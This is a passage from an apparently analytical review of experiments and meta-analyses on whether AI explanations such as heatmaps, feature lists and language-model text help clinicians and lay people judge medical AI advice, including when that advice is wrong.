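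When the program was right, the participants' accuracy stayed at 49.2 per cent after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 62.6 per cent after they saw the diagnosis. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3 to 58.8 per cent after the heatmap and to 57.5 per cent after the diagnosis. On films that showed an abnormality, the drop after the heatmap was statistically significant. Students changed their minds more often than qualified radiographers, and more often for the worse. Each participant judged only three examinations, and four in ten did so on a mobile phone, so the exact percentages mean little. But the results give little sign that the heatmap alone helped people see what was on the film.

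In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller experiment with more experienced readers, 12 radiographers who write diagnostic reports as part of their job. The radiographers almost never said that the heatmaps and diagnoses would change their minds. The better a heatmap matched the place where they had already found the abnormality, the more they trusted the program. That is reasonable for experts, but it means the heatmaps inspired the most trust when the radiographers needed them least. The experiment treated the participants' majority view as the correct answer for each film, so it couldn't reveal cases in which the program was right and the majority was wrong.

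A mammography experiment that added a list of features had a similar result. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated each breast in 15 mammograms on the standard five-point scale of suspicion. They believed a real program was advising them, but the experimenters had written the suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, others could also open a heatmap, and a further group could open both a heatmap and a bar chart of features, such as the shape and margin of a mass and the patient's age. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps and scored the features.

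The radiologists were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. Some of that gap in accuracy may come from the cases themselves, because every radiologist got wrong suggestions on the same breasts, whereas Prinster's team paired each film with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83 per cent of the cases where they could, but looked at the features for more than two seconds in only 9 per cent. We therefore learn little from the pilot about whether feature lists work, except that busy readers may not look at them. The researchers also showed other groups videos praising or criticising AI, and these did not change the error rate either. With 92 people divided among seven groups, a modest effect of the explanations or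 the videos would have been easy to miss.

### More detail and faulty detail

Clinicians might benefit from more information than a bare heatmap provides. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 radiologists, oncologists and other clinicians who work with breast cancer. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with a program that had been right on 81 per cent of images. They used the program in four rounds of ten images each. It gave its answer in the first round, added a probability for each class in the second, added the tumour's location in the third, and marked the location at two levels of confidence in the fourth.

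Accuracy was higher with every version of the program than without it. It was about seven points lower in both rounds that showed the location than with the plain answer, and showing probabilities made no difference. The final version also took longer to use and was harder to understand. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the four versions.

All the clinicians went through the rounds in the same order, so they may just have been tired by the end, and the seven-point difference amounts to less than one image in ten. One network drew the tumour's boundary and another classified the image, so the outline didn't necessarily show what the classification depended on. The experiment gives reason not to assume that more detail is better, but it isn't strong evidence that tumour outlines do harm.

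He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested lists of features more directly in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. They gave eight clinicians the records of 40 hospital patients and compared the clinicians' insulin doses with those of three specialists. The researchers' program recommends a dose and lists the ten items that most affected it, such as yesterday's blood sugar or an earlier injection, using a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of items. The stages of the study were at least a week apart.

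| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians did significantly better when the AI gave a dose with an explanation than when they had no AI, and most of the improvement was among the less experienced ones. They did not do significantly better with the explanation than with the AI's dose alone. Yet the explanation further raised their confidence, including among senior clinicians, whose doses hardly improved.

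He and colleagues then tested whether any list would have had the same effect. For ten cases, they shuffled the items and their contributions without telling the clinicians, so that a fall in blood sugar might appear as a reason for more insulin. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. Encouragingly, this shows that the clinicians read the explanations and responded to the content, but it also means that a bad explanation can make a dose recommendation less useful. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a doctor who sensibly loses confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation may score lower.

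The software that produced the sound explanations followed rules that specialists had added after reviewing earlier versions. The rules stopped it from giving explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge, which raised the agreement between its top ten items and the experts' choices from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent. They did not change the network that chose the dose. If that network raised a dose because blood sugar had fallen, the rules would tend to hide the mistake from the doctor.

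### Where annotations helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of head CT scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in the brain on 50 scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the program's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. With annotations, participants rejected less of the program's correct advice and made better diagnoses, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

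Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives figures from the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The program was right in 80 per cent of cases. Compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). That would raise the accuracy of a reader who is right on 80 per cent of scans alone to about 88 per cent. But this figure includes the benefit of the answer itself and leaves out the cases where the advice was wrong. Annotations also made readers less likely to reject good advice, which is better evidence for the annotations.

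Gaube and colleagues also found that rejecting good advice did more damage than accepting bad advice. This is partly because good advice is more common. With 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 15 per cent of the good advice makes six mistakes, while one who accepts half of the bad advice makes five. *Calibrating Reliance*, which describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also reports that ignoring good advice was the more common and more harmful error. An explanation that persuades people to agree can therefore help overall if the program is right often enough, but a hospital with a worse program, or the same program and a new scanner, couldn't count on that benefit.

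Annotations might work better for bleeding than heatmaps did for respiratory failure because fresh blood on a CT scan is in a particular place, and a doctor who looks there again can often see it for herself. Diagnosing pneumonia depends on the whole patient, and a heatmap patch over a hazy lung rarely shows a doctor something she had overlooked. Annotations offer less protection when the program misses a bleed, because it has nothing to mark.

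Two other experiments support the same conclusion. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that in one of them, 223 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays more accurately when the advice came with a visual annotation. But the advice was always correct, so the experiment could show only the benefit of following it.

The other included a poor system as well as a good one. According to Medical Xpress (2023), radiologists outlined brain tumours 690 times with help from machine-learning systems. They learned from a good system, and their performance could fall after they used a poor one that gave no explanations. With explanations, they avoided picking up its errors, and some learned from its mistakes. Jabbour's group looked for this protection and didn't find it. The difference may be due to the task, because a radiologist can compare a proposed outline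 with the visible edge of the tumour, point by point, but can't check a pneumonia score against an X-ray in the same way.

### What prepared cases leave out

Vignettes make these comparisons possible. It would be unethical to give hospital doctors a pneumonia detector that secretly predicts age, and with real patients it may take weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right. But the participants could not examine a patient, ask a colleague or order another test. They may have taken less care than they would at work, or they may have taken more because they had fewer interruptions and knew that someone was studying their answers.

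Several of the explanations were also imitations. Radiologists who knew what a sensible explanation would look like made the boxes for ChestAId and the heatmaps for the mammograms. Such experiments test how people respond to a tidy, plausible explanation. No network was involved, so they can't show whether a real method would give the reader any information about one.

Most participants had little chance to learn, either. In the procedures that Prinster's and Jin's groups describe, doctors aren't told the right answer after each case. A doctor who used one program for a year and followed up her patients might discover that it tends to be wrong when its heatmap spreads beyond the lungs. She would then have the track record she needs to use the heatmap as a warning. An experiment with eight films can't rule out this kind of learning.

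A doctor might equally stop looking at the heatmaps. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's experiment came from a biased model, and the advice was wrong for a quarter of ChestAId's films and a fifth of the brain scans. A program that a hospital has chosen carefully should be wrong much less often. If it is wrong on one film in 20, a doctor will mostly see correct predictions, and experiments this short can't show how closely she would still examine the heatmaps after seeing so many.

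## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Two large experiments from 2026 tested whether written explanations help people judge medical images, and their results seem to conflict. In one, text misled lay people more than any other kind of explanation, and family doctors gained least from it. In the other, radiologists made their best diagnoses when they were shown step-by-step reasoning.

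### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the 2025 preprint gives the detailed figures. After a short tutorial on the signs of melanoma, each person judged 12 photographs. The team had deliberately chosen ten that a neural network had classified correctly and two that it had classified incorrectly.

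One group saw only the network's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the label the network had predicted, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, wrote the explanations. The team gave it the photograph and the network's label and told it to give reasons for that diagnosis in short bullet points, so when the label was wrong, it wrote an argument for the wrong diagnosis.

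The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, among participants who gave their own answer before they saw the advice.

| Shown with the prediction | Network right | Network wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

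Lead author Orson Xu gives the same figures for text, a gain of about 13 per cent and a loss of about 21 per cent, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the published version.

The explanations that helped more when the network was right also did more harm when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so participants had agreed with the network whenever both were right or both were wrong. Text therefore raised agreement with right advice by 13.4 points and agreement with wrong advice by 21.1. Some of that imbalance was hard to avoid. Participants were right on about 70 per cent of photographs unaided, so they already agreed with most of the right advice, and agreement with it could rise less. But an explanation that helped people recognise wrong advice would have reduced the loss in the middle column, and text increased it.

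Compared with the bare prediction, text brought an extra gain in accuracy when the advice was right and an extra loss when it was wrong, but neither effect was statistically significant (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108). The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.032), so there is better evidence that text made people's accuracy depend more on whether the network was right than there is for either effect alone.

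Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the network was right but the explanation was poor, text still raised accuracy about 11 points more than heatmaps did and about 9 points more than similar photographs did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

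GPT-4V rarely invented features. In one case, the network mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person who checks this against the photograph may well find it true and take it as confirmation of melanoma. But some harmless moles are lopsided too, and a person needs some experience of moles to know how strongly that sign suggests melanoma.

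### When persuasive text raises the average

Compared with the bare prediction, text added 4.8 points when the network was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If a is the share of cases in which the network is right, text gives the higher average accuracy when

a × 4.8 > (1 − a) × 6.5

which means that a must be above 6.5/11.3, or about 58 per cent. The next table applies the same two effects to 1,000 photographs, for networks of different quality.

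| Network's accuracy | Extra right answers because of text | Extra wrong answers because of text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 33 |
| 58% | 28 | 27 |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | 40 | 11 |
| 95% | 46 | 3 |

In every row of the table, written explanations have exactly the same effect on people, who agree with the network more often whether it is right or wrong. Their results improve down the table only because the network becomes more accurate. A hospital that measured only the average result could mistake this deference for better judgement.

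A network must be right slightly more than 58 per cent of the time to be worth consulting. By the same calculation, lay people do better with the bare prediction than alone if the network is right more than 63 per cent of the time, and better with text than alone if it is right more than 61 per cent of the time. If the network were right on 60 per cent of photographs, people would do better with text than with the bare prediction, but best alone.

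These thresholds are rough. The effects behind them are uncertain, and they would probably change if users noticed that a network was often wrong. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm may cost only a visit to a doctor. If the mistakes that text causes are k times as harmful as the ones it prevents, the condition becomes

a × 4.8 > k × (1 − a) × 6.5

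For the network in the experiment, text does more harm than good once k is above about 3.7. This is a realistic concern because nearly all the benefit of AI advice was in judging harmless moles. Across all four displays, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on melanomas.

### Primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues set a much harder task, showing 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin conditions such as eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin, and asking them to type in their three most likely diagnoses. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, while the network was right in about 79 per cent of cases.

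In the preprint, physicians improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with text. Zewe reports that in the published version, too, clinicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from text. But the preprint's 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and text is not significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better, so the text may not have reduced the physicians' improvement.

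When the network was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any display. Xu's group concludes that they resisted bad advice, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. But the physicians were right in only one case out of nine, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the network's wrong diagnosis has also followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. To measure resistance, researchers would have to count how often physicians switched to the network's wrong answer.

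A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives somewhat better evidence that experience helps. Xu's group called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the network was right. After adjustment for other differences, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential. But the label also depends on skill. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who knows little dermatology will probably misdiagnose all of those cases even without seeing the network's answer.

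The same problem affects a finding about the lay participants. Those classified as deferential were right on 65.8 per cent of photographs before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5 per cent for the others. This way of classifying people would produce some of the difference by itself, though the people who most need help may also be the easiest to mislead.

Text explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could matter because a physician who is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

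### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran the more favourable experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. Here the language model, GPT-4, made the diagnosis as well as explaining it.

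The team randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One had no AI (24 people), and the others saw a single diagnosis (24), a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23). In the table, radiologists count as following wrong advice if their diagnosis matched GPT-4's wrong one or, in the group that saw a list, the first diagnosis on it. Paired figures are for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases in which it wasn't.

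| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% and 31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% and 80% |
| Step by step | 16 of 20 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did override wrong advice far more often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. But radiologists who saw a single diagnosis overrode wrong advice just as often as those who saw the reasoning. If the reasoning exposed errors, radiologists should have overridden wrong advice more often with it than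 with a diagnosis alone.

The plain answer also often included a brief reason. It averaged 63 words, while the step-by-step version averaged 189, so the experiment compares short explanations with long ones more than it compares explanation with no explanation.

A larger problem is that the format changed the diagnosis. Asking a language model to reason step by step often improves its answer, and here GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it did so and 75 per cent when it didn't. For example, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from a patient's eye when it reasoned step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, the list began with another kind of cancer and didn't include melanoma. The radiologists who saw the reasoning also saw the right answer, so their better diagnoses may not be due to the reasoning.

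The difference between 75 and 80 per cent is one case in 20. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those given a single diagnosis. If every radiologist had got that one case right with correct advice and wrong with incorrect advice, it would explain five of those points. The true contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have got the case right even with incorrect advice.

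Spitzer's group checked for this problem in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage, with the odds of a right diagnosis about 1.7 times as high as with a single diagnosis (p = 0.016). Second, they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or incorrect in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 per cent with the list, 89.6 per cent with a single diagnosis and 77.6 per cent without AI. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in this subset.

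Spitzer's group rightly points out that the stricter check removes the cases in which AI support made the biggest difference. But the groups received different advice in those cases, so comparing them there can't isolate the effect of the reasoning. The statistical model keeps these cases but relies on the assumption that correct advice helps equally in easy and hard cases. The advantage over a single diagnosis also fell just short of significance (p = 0.081) when the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The experiment provides some evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists, but it doesn't establish that.

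There is even less evidence about wrong advice. When GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, it was wrong in only four cases, which 23 radiologists each read, giving 92 readings. It was wrong in five cases when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave the list, so the rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice come partly from different cases. These rates may differ partly because some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others, whatever the explanation.

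On these 20 cases, GPT-4 alone also did better than any of the four groups, so anything that made the radiologists agree with it more often would have tended to raise their average score, as it did for the lay people judging moles. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have used their opinions to choose one.

### Right advice with wrong reasons

If people use an explanation to judge a diagnosis, mistakes in the explanation should affect whether they accept the diagnosis. The radiologists in Spitzer's study accepted right diagnoses 91 per cent of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94 per cent of the time when it contained errors. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the reasoning. With the other formats, they accepted right diagnoses less often when the explanation was faulty, 81 per cent of the time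 instead of 90 with a single diagnosis and 75 per cent instead of 88 with the list. These comparisons also involve different cases, so the drop might have other causes.

In an older but more direct test of the question, *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with text, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. A small model trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the text.

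Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the advice was right. Kayser and colleagues name the four resulting combinations as follows.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly correct | Convincing | Misleading |
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Confusing | Revealing |

Convincing and revealing explanations improved the participants' decisions, and confusing and misleading ones made them worse. In one confusing case, the model correctly reported aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs) but explained it badly. Participants noticed that something was wrong with the explanation and rejected the correct diagnosis, so they did worse than with the same advice and no explanation.

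A misleading explanation is harder to guard against, because every finding it describes may be real. The model can describe a real shadow on the film and attribute it to the wrong disease. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs. The radiologists rated its explanation highly, and participants were more likely to agree with the wrong advice when they saw the explanation.

Under the odds formula, checking the facts in an explanation therefore helps only if good explanations are more common with right advice than with wrong advice. Kayser's group chose cases to give a wide spread of explanation quality, so the experiment can't show how often the four combinations would occur in a hospital. A developer could find out by having radiologists rate a random sample of a system's explanations.

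Text explanations alone led participants to rely on the advice too much. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful display overall. A doctor can compare the highlighted area with the place the text describes, and a mismatch may make her look again. This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one heatmap method with one small model, and its cases had an unusually even mix of good and bad explanations.

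### How far the two large experiments disagree

In the dermatology study, text most clearly harmed lay people, and the radiology study had no lay participants. Compared with a prediction or a single diagnosis, text changed accuracy by −8.1 points (interval −20.7 to 4.4) for physicians in the dermatology study and by +7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) for radiologists in the other. Although the estimates have opposite signs, both results are consistent with a true benefit of two or three points for doctors.

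The doctors also differed in what they knew. The radiologists were reading scans, which is their speciality, while the primary care physicians were naming skin diseases that they mostly failed to recognise. Doctors who know which findings to expect can check each step of an explanation against the image, while doctors without that knowledge have little to check it against and may spend their effort reading the explanation instead of examining the photograph.

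The studies also used the text differently. Xu's group kept the diagnosis the same and changed only what accompanied it, while Spitzer's group tested a language model's whole output, as a doctor would see it in practice. The Spitzer result is therefore relevant to a hospital choosing how to prompt a model, even if the entire benefit came from better answers.

Neither study shows that doctors rejected wrong advice more often when they saw a written explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. When the network was wrong, the primary care physicians' change in accuracy was 2.8 points more favourable with the explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

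### Showing the advice first

All the changes in accuracy for lay people and primary care physicians come from participants who answered before they saw the advice. Xu's group assigned others to see the advice from the start. These participants answered and then reconsidered with the advice hidden, so everyone made two decisions about each case.

Whether people saw the advice before or after giving a first answer made no significant difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who answered first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the advice first (p = 0.650), and physicians who answered first were 2.0 points less accurate (p = 0.572). The share of deferential lay people was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group with written explanations. Neither increase was significant after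 the team adjusted for other differences, although Columbia DBMI presents the effect on physicians as a clear finding.

Xu's group nevertheless recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The AI could then suggest other conditions to consider, according to Zewe. Committing first would preserve the clinicians' independent opinions, which are useful when they and the AI disagree, but the experiment gives little evidence that it would make their final diagnoses more accurate.

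Some evidence also favours early advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but did little when they saw them afterwards. These findings are compatible if early advice has more influence than later advice. Like persuasive text, it would then help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong. The better order would depend on how good the software is.

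People who send an app a photo of a mole usually see its answer before forming their own opinion. If seeing advice early does make people defer to it more, the 21.1-point loss among lay people who answered before seeing the advice may understate the loss among people using such apps at home.

### What newer models would change

Both large experiments, including the radiology study that ran in late 2025, used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024, which are now several generations old. A newer model that made fewer mistakes would raise the average further above the 58 per cent threshold, and written explanations would look better in any study that reported only average accuracy.

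Better models don't necessarily make people better at recognising the mistakes that remain. Those mistakes will probably be concentrated in cases where the image is deceptive, such as a harmless mole with an irregular edge. A capable model could describe such an image accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion, and Kayser's group found that this combination misleads people.

Some results may depend more on the instructions than on the model. Xu's group told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and to add nothing else, and they acknowledge that this may have made the text sound too confident. A developer could instead ask for the evidence both for and against the diagnosis. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, wants health software that can tell users not to rely heavily on an answer. Neither experiment tested text like that, so its effect on lay people is unknown.

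Newer models could also make Spitzer's question easier to answer. If a model reasons before every answer, whether or not the user sees the reasoning, researchers can show one group of doctors only the diagnosis and another group the same diagnosis with the reasoning. They would still need many more than four wrong diagnoses to find out whether the reasoning helps doctors reject them.

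## Pooled results across studies, in medicine and outside it

Most of the experiments with clinicians and lay people were too small to show whether adding an explanation to a prediction helps a little or not at all. A meta-analysis addresses this by combining many experiments and giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the experiments score people in different ways, it first converts each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of five percentage points.

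### A small average benefit

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. In every experiment, people sorted cases into categories, and a different group used each display.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
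| The same, experiments at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, experiments at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

With a ten-point spread, AI with explanations would raise accuracy by about five points over no AI, but by less than one point over AI without explanations. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction.

Even the small gain is doubtful. Haag rated the experiments with a standard checklist for randomised trials. Some didn't describe how they assigned people to groups, and others dropped participants after assigning them. Experiments with worse ratings reported larger benefits from explanations. Without the four experiments at high risk of bias, the estimate falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The ratings were also fairly lenient, because an experiment could count as low risk without a published analysis plan.

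A small positive average also doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad, because deferring more to a mostly accurate AI would produce the same result. Haag couldn't test for this because most of the articles didn't report enough information to account for the AI's accuracy.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The estimate was 0.11 for explanations that score each input's importance (including heatmaps), 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. But the interval for examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so they could be more than twice as helpful as importance scores, or slightly harmful.

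An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reached nearly the same averages from much less evidence, only nine articles. It found a difference of 0.59 over no AI and a non-significant 0.07 over AI alone. For explanations against AI alone, the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. A hospital therefore learns little about its own program from the average and faces the reference-class problem again, with experiments in place of patients.

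### Why the review of clinicians is more hopeful

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, all on clinicians and medical images. Heatmaps and related methods mostly improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, while explanations using similar cases, counterfactuals or named concepts were more often associated with better decisions too.

They counted results by direction rather than calculating an average effect, because the studies differed too much in their images, tasks and measurements. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. This looks much better than a standardised difference of 0.09, but the studies could compare explained AI with no AI at all. One of the improvements is the neurosurgeons' gain in grading brain tumours, nearly all of which came before they saw a heatmap.

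The evidence for examples is also thinner than the overall pattern suggests. The study that Ud Din and colleagues rated most rigorous had 118 participants, who understood and trusted counterfactual images more than LIME or another heatmap method. But the participants weren't experts, and trust and satisfaction are subjective. In a study of 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when they saw similar cases. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. These two clinician studies were the only successes among six that explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong predictions. Two of the other four found that explanations made things worse.

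The best comparison between heatmaps and explanations based on named concepts comes from prostate MRI scans. Ten radiologists found heatmaps of these scans hard to interpret and of no clinical use. In a separate study, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on concepts. This is encouraging, though the two studies had different designs. In a third study, concept scores and prototypes made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

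The two reviews can therefore both be right about their own evidence. Haag measured only accuracy and left out experiments in which the same people tried several displays. That rule excludes many clinical studies, since doctors are hard to recruit and researchers prefer to test each one several times. Haag's categories also don't include concepts. Ud Din and colleagues included all of these, but rated about 60 per cent of the studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, mainly because so few clinicians took part.

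Small studies are unreliable when the true effect is small. If each person sees only one display, an experiment needs about 1,900 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. The median study in the clinical review had ten clinicians, and all 51 studies together had 861. Testing each doctor with every display reduces the number needed, but a study of ten doctors will still usually miss a small benefit, and will probably exaggerate any it does find. Explanations based on similar cases or concepts deserve larger trials, but the review doesn't establish that they work better than heatmaps.

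### Learning from outcomes

Few of these experiments told participants whether their answers were right. This could matter a great deal, because people cannot use a convincing explanation as evidence until they know how often such explanations have accompanied wrong predictions.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, used 74 studies that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone had collected in 2024. Vaccaro's group had asked whether a person working with an AI does better than whichever of them does better alone, and found that, on average, the pairs did worse. This is a demanding comparison. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 90 per cent and the pair 85 per cent, the person has gained 15 points, but the pair is still less accurate than the AI alone.

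Berger and colleagues then separated the results by whether participants learned the correct answer as they went along. Ten of the 74 studies gave this feedback.

| Display | Pair compared with the better of the two alone | 95% interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 | 24 |

The rows differ by about 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

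This idea is plausible but has weak support so far. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, on tasks such as classifying beer reviews and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. None of the 74 studies assigned some people to get feedback and others not, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. The pattern kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time. They also note that average scores may understate learning because they include the early trials, before participants had learned anything.

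The amount of practice also matters, and the median experiment had 30 trials. If an AI is wrong 15 per cent of the time, a participant will see about four or five mistakes in 30 trials, which is hardly enough to learn what its explanations look like when it is wrong. A doctor whose program errs once in 20 cases would need about 400 cases with known outcomes to see 20 mistakes.

### When recoveries contradict the AI

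Doctors also don't always learn from feedback. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. They received no explanation of the labels, which were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

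| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

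The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, their own decisions helped to hide the mistake. They gave the drug to more of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients than of the other 30, so about 19 of the first group would typically recover, compared with about 14 of the second. To notice that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare only the patients she had treated, whose recovery rates were about 70% in both groups (perhaps 19 of 27 and 12 of 17).

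Those numbers are too small to rule out a real difference between the groups of up to about 28 percentage points. A physician who assumed that someone had tested the AI could therefore reasonably keep some faith in its labels. Vinas and colleagues accept that their experiments can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. A physician there typically treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at the same rate. These results rule out a benefit above roughly 23 points on the rating scale, yet the average ratings were 68 and 47.

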